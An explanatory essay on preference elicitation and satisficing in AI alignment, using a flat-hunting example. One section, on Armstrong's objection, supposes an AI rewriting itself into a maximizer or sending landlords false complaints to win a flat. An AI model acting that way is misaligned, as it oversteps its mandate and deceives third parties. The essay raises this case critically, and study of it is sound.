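# Whether AI systems should intervene in human deliberation to clarify preferences

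## What is the question, and why would an AI need to intervene at all?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Most of its methods begin with preferences. A system observes what people choose, or asks them which of two answers they like better, and developers adjust its behaviour to fit. Developers usually have the system aim for the best result it can get by that measure, but it could instead aim for a result that the person finds good enough. Even then, the system has to find out what would be good enough for that person, and people often cannot say. It could try to find out by changing how the person decides, for example by prompting them to reflect, showing them options they had never seen, or telling them facts they did not know.

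Whether an AI should intervene in a person's deliberation is partly a technical question, because some prompts and facts would reveal a lot about the person's preferences and others would reveal nothing. It is also an ethical question, because a person who decides with an AI's help may end up wanting something different from what they would have wanted on their own.

### Preferences and standards

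The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as someone's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, of the form "A prefers X to Y". By this definition, liking quiet is not yet a preference, but preferring a quiet flat with a long commute to a noisy flat with a short one is.

Maximizing means choosing the option with the highest value or, under uncertainty, the highest expected value. In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out, each possible consequence xᵢ of an option P has a probability pᵢ and a utility u(xᵢ), a number for how much the person wants it. The value of the option is the sum

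V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

and the maximizer takes the option with the largest V. This asks a lot of the person whose preferences supply the numbers. For any two options they must prefer one or be indifferent between them, and their rankings must never run in a circle. The "economic man" of the textbooks also knows every option and foresees every consequence.

Herbert Simon, the economist who coined the term "bounded rationality", wanted a theory for creatures with the information and computing power that people really have. He said that people satisfice, a word that EBSCO's *Bounded Rationality* explains as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". To satisfice is to choose an option that meets a standard of good enough instead of looking for the best one. The standard is the aspiration level. Someone who takes the first flat they see with a bedroom facing away from the street and a rent below a certain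 sum is satisficing, and those two conditions make up their aspiration level. (Theorists have turned this idea into several formal models, which do not all recommend the same choices.)

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by observing them, asking them or giving them choices. Software now does some of this in ordinary conversation. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on a large language model that keeps a running estimate of a user's preferences and uses a statistical method to choose the next question.

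### Three flats

Suppose an AI is choosing a flat for someone. It knows that they care about quiet and a short commute, but not which matters more to them. From what it has seen, it puts a probability of 0.6 on quiet mattering more and 0.4 on the commute mattering more. Three flats are available, scored out of 100 for how good they would be for the person under each possibility.

| Flat | Cares mostly about quiet (probability 0.6) | Cares mostly about a short commute (probability 0.4) |
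|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 95 |
| C | 70 | 70 |

For example, A might be on a silent street a long way out, B above a bar next to the station, and C somewhere unremarkable in between. An aspiration level would be the lowest score the person considers good enough, and the AI may not know what that score is.

The two types of tenant look at the same attributes and weigh them differently. So do the users in *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for how well language models fit their reasoning to the individual user. In its medical example, one patient puts empathy and plain words first, because these reduce anxiety, while another wants the medical terms and does not much mind about empathy. A system that knew only that empathy and terminology were relevant could not serve either patient well.

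The figure of 0.6 is ambiguous. The person may know that they want quiet, and only the AI is unsure, in which case a single question would be enough. They may not have worked it out yet, but would reach one particular answer if they thought about it or spent a week living above a bar. Or they could come to care more about either quiet or commuting, depending on how the search goes, and there is no fact yet for the AI to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between gaps in a person's preferences that can close in exactly one way and gaps that can close in several. It adds gaps that cannot close at all, because the advantages on either side have no common measure. For example, someone may be unable to say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. If quiet and commuting were like that for our tenant, the scores in the table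 would not represent real preferences. That seems far-fetched for flats, but less so for a choice between a career abroad and a life near ageing parents.

### Why watching may not be enough

The least intrusive way to learn about the tenant is to look at what they have already done. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and leaving out mental states altogether. Most economists never went that far, but AI researchers adopted a weaker version of the idea. Their most common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. A system that sees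 enough choices can use this model to estimate U.

The model treats mistakes as noise, but human mistakes are systematic. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge small probabilities and react to how a choice is worded. More observations average out noise but not these biases. A system also cannot simply learn the biases along with the preferences. The paper cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone, even with a rule favouring simpler explanations, cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people systematically pursue what they want least. The paper proposes assuming that people make errors because they sensibly economise on time and thought, and giving more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. This assumption is reasonable, but it has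 to be built into the system because the system cannot learn it from observing behaviour.

An AI can't always tell what someone wants from what they have chosen. It might learn that its client has lived for six years beside a railway line, ten minutes from work. The client may value a short commute. Or they may have viewed the place on a Sunday, when few trains ran, and regretted it ever since. They may never have lived anywhere quiet and not know what they are missing. They may have taken over the lease from a friend and never given the matter any thought. The record of choices is the same in every case. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships, which looks the same from outside whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) adds that surroundings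 constrain people's actions, and that preferences can adapt to narrow circumstances.

Some preferences can't be inferred from behaviour. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a novice buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which terrain is safe to walk on. No purchase reveals their view of lug depth, and asking them about it doesn't help either. In the paper's study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, they could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small and counted any non-empty answer as a preference, so it provides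 little evidence about whether the answers would last. Still, the results make it hard to assume that users start with a complete set of preferences.

Psychologists call preferences *constructed* when people form them while making a choice or answering a question, instead of retrieving them from memory. The extent to which this happens is an empirical question, but when it does, a system that only observes people has to wait for something else to prompt them to form the preference.

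### Three kinds of intervention

Here, an AI intervenes when it changes how a person deliberates, what they sample or what they are told, in order to learn their preferences.

Deliberation is a person's weighing of reasons and options before they choose. A friend can intervene in this by asking someone about to accept a job to describe an ordinary Wednesday in it. The answer may surprise them both, even though the friend has added no new offer or fact.

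A cheesemonger who gives a customer a slice of a cheese they would never have asked for intervenes on sampling, meaning which options and experiences a person encounters. Sampling also includes which considerations come to mind, and this part of it overlaps with deliberation.

The third kind changes what a person knows. For example, a pharmacist might tell a customer that a cheaper tablet has the same active ingredient as the branded one they picked up. The customer's tastes and options haven't changed, but they may now choose differently.

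Saracay and colleagues arrive at a similar set of tools for shopping assistants. A clarifying question is enough for a feature like price, where the shopper already knows the answer. For other features, shoppers need example options because they recognise what they like only when they see it. A shopper choosing between two unfamiliar fabrics, viscose and lyocell, needs a technical explanation. These tools don't exactly match the kinds of intervention, because the clarifying question only retrieves an answer the shopper already has, while a prompt to reflect is meant to help produce one.

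In practice it can be hard to separate fetching preferences from producing them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which draws lessons from a project on helping people specify what they want in their feeds, treats a system's suggestions as shaping preferences as well as helping to express them. For example, an AI that asks the tenant "Would you mind a bar downstairs?" makes them think about bars, even if they weren't doing so already.

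### Three places to start from

How much of this an AI should do depends a good deal on what one takes preferences to be for.

One position takes people's preferences as they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize it, call it *preferentism* and divide it into four theses. The first is that people act, roughly, to maximize the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that being rational means maximizing expected utility. The third is that an AI serves one person by maximizing the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and the fourth is that it serves many people by doing the same for their combined preferences. Few researchers need to believe all four, but most alignment methods assume at least two.

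Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how dominant the view is. Of the 94 alignment papers they annotated, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% relied on some form of utility maximization, and 79% did not define values. They found the papers by following citations to four influential works, mostly about training on human feedback, which probably biases the sample towards preferences. They also found that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but that figure is unreliable because their annotators agreed on the question only about half the time.

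Preferentism has much in its favour. A system that accepts people's wants as they are assumes no authority over what they ought to want. The approach also works tolerably in narrow settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept it for groceries, travel plans and maths homework, where people mostly know how they would trade cost against quality. It is weakest when preferences are mistaken or uninformed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people defend the view that well-being consists in satisfying any preference whatever. Defenders of preferentism usually appeal instead to the preferences a person would have with better information and fewer biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that this version cannot define full information, or the conditions that disqualify a choice, without relying on a judgement from outside the theory. That seems right, although some of these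 judgements are easy to make, and we can discount a choice that rested on misreading the rent without a theory of human flourishing.

Another approach is to help people work out their preferences. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide users through a reflective dialogue until they can put their values into words an AI can use. The possible gain looks large. When Saracay and colleagues gave one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a shopper's complete preferences, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When the model instead talked for five turns with a simulated shopper whose preferences were half-formed, the shopper chose the right item from its recommendations only 27.6% of the time.

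Their simulated shopper, however, has a target item from the start and only has to become aware of its features. If an assistant talked the shopper into wanting something else, the benchmark would record a miss, just as it would for a bad search. Real tenants don't start with a target flat. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) responds to a critic, Queloz, who fears that advisers meant to help people with their aspirations could manipulate them where power is unequal. Lang replies that his design would exclude interference by third parties if developers honoured it. That protection would depend on someone making sure that developers did so.

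The remaining position is that something other than preferences should guide the AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding an AI to standards that fit its social role and are negotiated by the people affected. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which does not presume to know what a person wants. When the person's options seem incomparable, it helps them make an informed choice and stays agnostic about which option is best. It leaves room for their values to change through exploration and reflection, and does not manipulate the person. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why someone cares about something (health, for example, in order to be there for one's children) so that a system could tell a lasting value from an addiction or a fad.

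These proposals have drawbacks. A system that sorts someone's wishes into real values and mere impulses makes a judgement the person might reject. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer no definitive account of the good assistant, because they think society has to settle it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that an assistant held to the role-based standard would still have to learn the preferences of each person it helps, as a separate task from learning how to help. An AI might learn from an ideal of good assistance how to treat a tenant who is wavering between quiet and a short commute, but it would still have to find out whether this tenant would be happy above the bar.

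## What does it mean for a person or an AI to settle for good enough?

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) described simplifications that let people choose without the calculations of economic man. Someone selling a house, for example, decides on an acceptable price and treats each offer as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, without working out how much they would like each possible price.

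The offers also come one at a time, and the seller accepts the first satisfactory one, so they never need a complete list or ranking of offers. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* describes shoppers in the same way, and adds that a player in a game only has to look for a good move, not the best one. A searcher's choice therefore depends partly on the order in which options turn up.

In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who gets three good offers on the first morning will start to hope for more, and one who has had no offers by spring will lower the price.

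Simon's second paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), describes a simple animal that needs food, which is scattered around its environment, and can see only a short way ahead. It wanders until it sees food, then goes and eats it. Simon calculated its chances of survival from how plentiful the food is, how far the animal can see and how long it can last between meals. Where food is reasonably plentiful, the animal survives very well without anything like a utility function.

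An aspiration level that never moved could cause trouble, as Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, show with a simple learning rule. Their agent faces a *bandit task*, in which it chooses again and again among options whose average rewards it does not know, like a gambler in front of a row of slot machines. It gives each option the score

I = ρ · (r̄ − S)

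where ρ is the share of past trials spent on that option, r̄ is the option's average reward so far and S is the aspiration level. The agent then takes the option with the highest score.

Suppose the agent has tried option A 20 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and option B five times, with an average of 0.4. If S is 0.45, A scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B scores 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, so the agent stays with A. If S is 0.6, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.04, so the agent goes back to B, which it has tried less. The agent keeps exploring until it finds an option that meets its standard, and if no option can reach S, it never stops. In the simulations, adjusting S based on the evidence reduced the reward the agent lost by not always choosing the best option.

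In the same model, what a satisficer looks for depends on the level S. If S lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best options, only the best one qualifies, so the satisficer is looking for the same option as a maximizer.

### When stopping early is the best policy

A person might stop at good enough because the likely gain from searching further doesn't justify the effort. Or they might turn down a better option even when getting it would take no effort. The two cases look the same from outside until searching gets easier, when only the first person would look further.

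The case where search is costly has an exact solution. Suppose the tenant from the earlier example views flats one by one. Each viewing costs c, measured in the same points as the flats' scores, and the tenant can go back to a flat they have already seen. If the best flat so far scores r, a new flat with score u improves on it by u − r when u is higher and by nothing otherwise. One more viewing is worth its cost as long as the expected improvement is greater than c. The tenant should therefore stop at the level r where the two are equal:

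E[max(u − r, 0)] = c

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the left-hand side is (100 − r)²/200, which gives

r = 100 − √(200c)

If each viewing deducts 8 points, the stopping level r is 60. Four flats in ten score above that, so the tenant views 2.5 flats on average and accepts one with an average score of 80. If each viewing deducts 2 points, r is 80. Two flats in ten score above that, so the tenant views five on average and accepts one with an average score of 90. After the deductions, the tenant is left with an average of 60 points in the first case and 80 in the second, which equals r in both.

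This tenant behaves like a satisficer, but their goal is to maximize. They take the first flat that scores above a fixed level because that rule gives the highest expected score after costs.

An AI assistant that filters listings and books viewings might reduce the time and effort of seeing each flat from the equivalent of 8 points to 2, and a rational tenant would then hold out for 80 instead of 60. Flat C, which scored 70 whether the tenant cared about quiet or the commute, would have ended the search without the assistant but not with it. If the assistant could judge flats alone, at the equivalent of 0.02 points each, the tenant would hold out for 98 and the search would take 50 flats on average. The time and effort are unlikely to fall that far while the tenant still has to stand in the bedroom and listen for the bar, but a smaller reduction can still change which flat the tenant takes.

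This makes it harder for an AI to find out what would be good enough. The tenant may have said truthfully that 60 would do when every viewing took an evening, but that answer is out of date once the assistant has made viewings easy. The AI's help has changed the tenant's aspiration level, even though their tastes are the same and nobody has manipulated them.

The formula assumes that the tenant knows how scores are distributed and can tell a flat's score from a viewing, but few tenants know either. Simon's rougher adjustment requires much less knowledge and shifts the tenant's standard in the same direction, since good options seem easier to find when searching takes little time or money.

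### How people searched in an experiment

Final choices give little evidence about how a person searched. Someone who picks the seventh option on a list may have read the whole list or stopped there. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin designed an experiment to reveal the steps leading up to the final choice.

Each option was a sum of money written as an arithmetic problem in words, such as "nine plus four minus six". Participants received the amount their chosen option came to, so the best option was the same for everyone, but finding it took effort. The lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option involved either three or seven operations. When participants simply made a choice, they missed the best option about 38% of the time. This rate ranged from about 7% with 10 options of three operations each to about 65% with 40 options of seven operations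 each.

In the other version, participants could change their selection as often as they liked during the round, and the experimenters paid them for whatever they had selected at a randomly chosen moment. This gave them a reason to always keep their selection on the best option they had found so far, so the sequence of selections recorded the course of their search.

Most participants behaved much as Simon described. They mostly switched from smaller amounts to larger ones, as people do when they examine options one by one and keep the best. Most also appeared to search until they found an amount above a certain level, then stop. This level was lower when the sums were longer, as the stopping rule predicts, because each option then took more work to check.

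However, the level was higher for longer lists, which the stopping rule does not predict. With a fixed cost for each option, r is the same whether ten options remain or forty. Perhaps participants felt that a list of forty must contain something very good. Whatever the reason, the length of the list affected what they considered good enough when it should have made no difference, and an AI that draws up the list would control its length.

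The experiment is good evidence that people look at options one at a time and stop when one meets their threshold. It is less useful for understanding how people choose flats, because two people can disagree about which flat is better and one person can be unsure. Caplin and his colleagues used money to remove that uncertainty.

### Turning down something better

The philosopher Michael Slote argued that satisficing can be reasonable even when finding a better option takes no time or effort. In *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), he describes someone at work in mid-afternoon who has had a good lunch. There are free snacks in a fridge beside the desk, and this person would enjoy one but doesn't take it because they are fine as they are. They are not on a diet or saving their appetite for dinner. Slote thinks this person is perfectly sensible and that a theory of rationality should allow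 for such choices.

Philip Pettit replied in the same year that such a person has no reason for their choice. They think one of two equally easy options is better, but they take the worse one. Being good enough explains why that option was acceptable, but not why they preferred it. Other critics, such as Michael Byron, suspect that the people in these examples have some further, unstated aim. The office worker may like being a person of moderate habits, in which case leaving the snack was the better option.

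Slote's example seems convincing mainly because so little is at stake. If the fridge held a cure for the worker's bad back, "I'm fine as I am" would sound strange. The disagreement may also depend partly on what "better" means. Pettit's objection is strong if the word means better by everything the person cares about, but weaker if it means better for the person, since people reasonably pass up things that would be good for them.

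Settling for good enough is harder to justify when an AI is choosing for someone else. A person may decline a snack without explaining why, but an agent who declined it for them would owe them an explanation. Similarly, if an AI knew of two flats that were equally easy to get, and knew its client would be happier in one, it would need a good reason to offer only the other.

AI designers do have a reason to make an AI settle for good enough, because the AI may be wrong about which flat is better. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) points out that maximizing a badly specified objective often produces extreme or nonsensical actions. An AI scores flats with an imperfect measure of what the tenant wants. The measure may be reliable enough near the middle of the scale, but an AI that searches very hard for the highest score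 will tend to find cases where the measure is wrong, such as a flat that scores well for quiet because it has been condemned. Researchers call this Goodhart's law. Neither Slote's office worker nor the tenant who stops because searching is a burden has this reason for stopping. It applies even when searching takes no effort, and an AI can often search with almost none.

### Why a floor does not keep a machine modest

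The obvious way to build a satisficing machine is to let it follow any plan whose expected value is at least some threshold e, with no preference among the plans that qualify.

Stuart Armstrong objected to this design in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A machine that can rewrite itself or build a successor could choose to turn itself into a maximizer. That plan has the highest expected value available, so if any plan reaches the threshold e, this one does too. The threshold rules out plans that do badly, but it doesn't rule out extreme ones.

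Suppose an AI is told to find its client a flat with an expected score of at least 70. It could book a viewing of flat C. It could also set up a program that gets the highest-scoring flat by any means, including sending landlords false complaints about the other applicants. Both plans meet the standard, and the goal gives the AI no reason to avoid the second.

Armstrong's title claims more than this shows. The machine has no objection to becoming a maximizer, but being indifferent to something is different from wanting it. There are still reasons to expect some pull in that direction. A machine that is unsure whether a moderate plan will reach 70 can be more confident about a maximizing one, and "get as much as possible" is a short and simple plan to find. Against that, a machine that examined ordinary plans first, as Simon's searcher might, would usually stop before it came to anything drastic.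 Its good behaviour would then come from the order in which it considered plans, and a designer would have to make sure of that order separately. (Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better part of a familiar set of actions, build in something of this kind.)

### Aiming at a target instead of a floor

Jobst Heitzig started the SatisfIA project, whose members include Dima and colleagues. Its agents try to make the expected result equal a target value or fall inside a target range, rather than be at least a certain value. If the top of the range is below the maximum possible result, a maximizer would overshoot it, so a plan to become a maximizer would not meet the target.

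That change is not enough by itself. An agent can hit any feasible average by making a weighted random choice between maximizing and minimizing. The project's members give the example of a machine tasked with returning the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. With the right odds, it could meet the target on average by causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm therefore looks for moderate actions at each step. With a single quantity to control, it works as follows.

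1. Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the task. For every situation, and for every action in it, it calculates the lowest and highest expected total that it could still reach.
2. It gives each available action an aspiration of its own. This is the current aspiration if it falls within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
3. It picks an action, by whatever criterion the designers like. If that action's aspiration is too high or too low, the agent pairs it with one that errs the other way, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the average come out right.
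4. It acts and sees where it has ended up. Its new aspiration sits at the same relative position in the new situation's range as the old one did in the action's range. Then it returns to the second step.

In one of the project's toy examples, a household robot shops for apples and aims for an average of 2.5 per trip. It can walk to the market, which always works, take a bus, which gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Its average can therefore be anywhere from 3 to 6 if it walks and from 2 to 4 if it takes the bus, and is 0 if it stays at home.

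Suppose the robot picks the bus. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the bus's range, so the robot doesn't need a second action. If the bus arrives in time, the range at the market is 3 to 6, and the robot aims for 3.75, a quarter of the way up, by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market on two trips out of three, the overall average is 2.5. If it had picked walking, the closest average to 2.5 it could aim for would be 3, so it would walk with probability 5/6 and stay at home with probability 1/6.

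Dima and colleagues extend this to several quantities at once. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The acceptable results form a region in a space with one dimension for each quantity. The region the agent can reach may have a complicated shape, so the algorithm approximates it with a *simplex*, the simplest shape with that many dimensions (a triangle for two quantities, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner of the simplex is the expected result of one fixed policy. The agent picks one action freely and one in the direction of each corner. It then chooses among these actions at random, with probabilities set so that the expected result stays inside the target region and the freely chosen action is as likely as possible.

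That free choice leaves room for extra caution. The paper suggests preferring actions that keep the result predictable, resemble what people usually do, or avoid situations where a malfunction could throw the agent's surroundings into disorder. Maximizing these criteria raises the same worry, so the paper advises against pushing any of them to its limit.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any feasible target if it has a correct model of its environment, can see the environment's exact state, and never returns to an earlier state. No household robot will meet those conditions exactly. Their numerical tests, run in small, randomly generated environments with two actions at each step, checked only how many attempts it takes to find suitable corner policies. That number seems to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. An earlier version of the agent, which learned by trial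 and error instead of starting with a model, showed promise on bandit tasks but struggled in simple grid worlds. An agent that aims at a target needs accurate numbers for every action, while a maximizer only has to know which action is best.

The approach answers part of Armstrong's objection. An agent that aims for 70 has a reason not to turn itself into something that maximizes the same score. It might still build or hire a maximizer for some other purpose, as long as the effects on the score averaged out, and the project defers that problem. Someone also has to specify the target region, which in the tenant's case is what the AI was trying to find out.

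### Thresholds in a language model

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) applies satisficing to the text that language models write. Developers often want an answer to be good in several ways at once, for example helpful and harmless, and they usually score each quality and maximize a weighted sum of the scores. The paper's method, SITAlign, instead maximizes one score and requires the others only to reach a threshold each.

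It does this while the model is writing, without retraining it. Before each *token* (a word or part of a word), the system takes ten candidates and estimates how the finished answer would score on each measure if it continued from there. It then raises or lowers the probability of each candidate z according to

new probability ∝ old probability · exp((1/β) · Σ λᵢ Qᵢ(z))

Here Qᵢ(z) is the estimated final score on measure i, and β controls how far the system may depart from the original model. The weight λᵢ is fixed at 1 for the main measure. For every other measure, λᵢ is zero while the answer scores comfortably above the threshold and positive when the threshold starts to constrain the answer. A weighted sum with fixed weights would keep giving up helpfulness to gain harmlessness, even in answers that were already harmless.

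The case for thresholds rests on a small preliminary test. Chehade and colleagues scored answers with an automatic measure of harmlessness that ran from −36 to 0, then asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless, so there was little to gain from raising the score further.

The main experiments used three small open models of about seven billion parameters. They paired helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and the quality of a summary with its faithfulness to the original. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a baseline model, and the threshold required an answer to do at least as well as the baseline half the time on the secondary measure. With harmlessness as the secondary measure, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of the leading weighted-sum method. With humour,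 it was about 10% higher. The weighted-sum method did better on the secondary measures, as expected, since it was still optimising for them. Raising SITAlign's threshold reduced helpfulness, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

SITAlign settles for good enough on every measure except the one it maximizes, so it could still over-optimize a faulty measure of helpfulness. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether their approach reduces this problem. The thresholds apply to expected scores, so an individual answer can fall below them. The standard for good enough came from GPT-4. The researchers suggest that human feedback could refine it, but in their experiments they did not ask any users what level of harmlessness or humour would be good enough.

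### Learning from people who were only getting by

Instead of asking people what they want, an AI could watch them work and assume that whatever they did was good enough for them. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from this idea. Most methods for learning by imitation treat a demonstration as nearly the best the person could do, but a beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be satisfied just to have avoided crashing.

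The method never tries to learn the beginner's standard. It relies on a list of costs that the person might care about, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation, without knowing how much each one matters. If the machine does better than the demonstration on every cost, the person should find the result acceptable however they weigh them. For each cost k, training reduces the quantity

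[αₖ · (machine's cost − person's cost) + 1]₊

where the brackets mean that negative values count as zero and αₖ sets a margin of safety. If αₖ is 0.5 and the person landed 6 metres from the pad, a machine that lands 5 metres away still has a penalty of 0.5. At 4 metres the penalty disappears, and the machine has nothing more to gain from this demonstration by landing closer.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making simple robots run. Each task had 100 demonstrations from a deliberately mediocre program. They scored each method by dividing how often it beat a demonstration on every performance measure by how often one randomly chosen demonstration beat another. Their method scored above 1 on all five tasks in most of its versions. Rival methods scored higher on three tasks, in one case 8.73 against 2.15,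 but the same methods scored zero on other tasks.

In a further test, people played the landing game with an Xbox controller and averaged 173 points. One version of the method averaged 193, while the best rival method scored −75. The other versions did far worse than the people, averaging between −487 and 6, so the method's success depended on which version was used.

The results also raise a doubt about the measure of acceptability. On the landing task with computer-made demonstrations, the version with the highest acceptability, at 2.24, averaged −269 points in the game, while the demonstrations averaged 113. It beat the demonstrations on the listed costs but still landed badly. A guarantee based on a list of costs depends on how well the list captures what matters, and Shah and colleagues say that learning the list without extra help from people is an open problem.

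The starting assumption also has a problem. One of the human landings scored −419, and it is hard to believe the player was satisfied with it. People sometimes fall short of their own standards, so doing slightly better than a crash does not show that a machine has learned what the player would call good enough. Nobody asked the players what they would accept, and the paper leaves to future work tasks in which acceptability is subjective and changes over time.

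## How much does a satisficing AI need to know about what people want?

An AI choosing a flat for someone can choose straight away or find out more about them first. The *value of information* is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn a fact before making it. A fact that couldn't change the decision has no value in this sense.

In the earlier example of the three flats, the AI puts a probability of 0.6 on the tenant caring mostly about quiet and 0.4 on the commute. If it chooses without asking, the expected scores are:

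- A: 0.6 · 90 + 0.4 · 50 = 74
- B: 0.6 · 40 + 0.4 · 95 = 62
- C: 0.6 · 70 + 0.4 · 70 = 70

A maximizer takes A. If it could first learn which type of tenant it had, it would take A for the quiet type and B for the commuting type, and the expected score would be 0.6 · 90 + 0.4 · 95 = 92. Knowing the type therefore adds 18 points to the expected score, and a maximizer should ask whenever asking would lower the score by less than that. The whole gain comes from the commuting type, for whom the AI switches from A to B.

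Eighteen points is an upper limit because the tenant's answer can be wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, following it gives an expected score of 82.4, so asking adds only 8.4 points.

### Why an uncertain AI has a reason to ask

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this reasoning into a model of how an AI should help someone. In their model, now usually called an *assistance game*, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, written θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot does well only if it does what the human wants, so it has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it, without the designer having to add either aim.

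Their example resembles the three flats. A robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 of either item is worth 45 on average, so a robot that has learned nothing makes the mixed batch. A robot that knew θ exactly could average about 68.

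The human goes first and can make two items. Someone with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. In the best joint strategy, they make one of each item, worth 1. They give up 0.02 to show the robot that they are nearly indifferent, and the robot then makes the mixed batch, worth 50 to them, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. A robot that assumed the human was acting as if alone would misread this choice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states more generally that the human's best strategy depends on both what the robot currently believes and what the human wants.

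An AI has this reason to ask only while it is uncertain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a version in which the AI learns from the preferences a person states, then acts, defers to the person or does nothing. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the AI will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about what they want. In the flats example, an AI that had wrongly become 99% sure that the tenant cared mostly about quiet would value the question at 0.01 · 45 = 0.45 points, and almost any drawback of asking would outweigh that.

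Even a human and an AI that cooperate perfectly may have to accept less than the best outcome. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the human's preferences can change from round to round. Their learning methods eventually average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would achieve. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about the limits of computation, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. This is a worst-case result, and many real tasks will be easier.

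All these models start with a human who already knows θ, unlike the shopper who has never heard of lug depth.

### When good enough needs no question

Now suppose the AI is a satisficer and the tenant's aspiration level is 65. Flat C is good enough for either type of tenant, so the AI can take it without asking. If the level is 80, C is not good enough for either type. The AI's best guess is then A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, but asking first guarantees success if the tenant answers correctly. The same probabilities apply at a level of 65 if someone else has already rented C.

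| Tenant's standard | Best choice without asking | Chance of meeting the standard without asking | Chance after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65, with C available | C | 1 | 1 |
| 65, without C | A | 0.6 | 1 |
| 80, with or without C | A | 0.6 | 1 |

The value of asking therefore depends on the options as much as on the person. If one of the available flats is safe and unremarkable, the AI may not need to find out anything about the tenant's priorities.

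Taking C without asking gives the tenant 70 points, while asking would have given them an average of 92. If the question takes ten seconds to answer, avoiding it isn't worth losing 22 points. Not asking makes sense if the tenant really doesn't care about gains above 65, if the scores are too unreliable for the difference to mean much, or if the question itself would do some harm.

### Good enough on average, or for this tenant?

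A designer might write the same standard as "an expected score of at least 65". Flat A passes with 74, although there is a 0.4 chance that the tenant would score it at 50. With C unavailable, an AI following this rule would choose A without asking the tenant anything, while an AI that had to be confident of giving this tenant at least 65 would ask first. An agency that used the first rule for thousands of similar tenants could report an average above 65 while falling short of 65 for four in ten of them.

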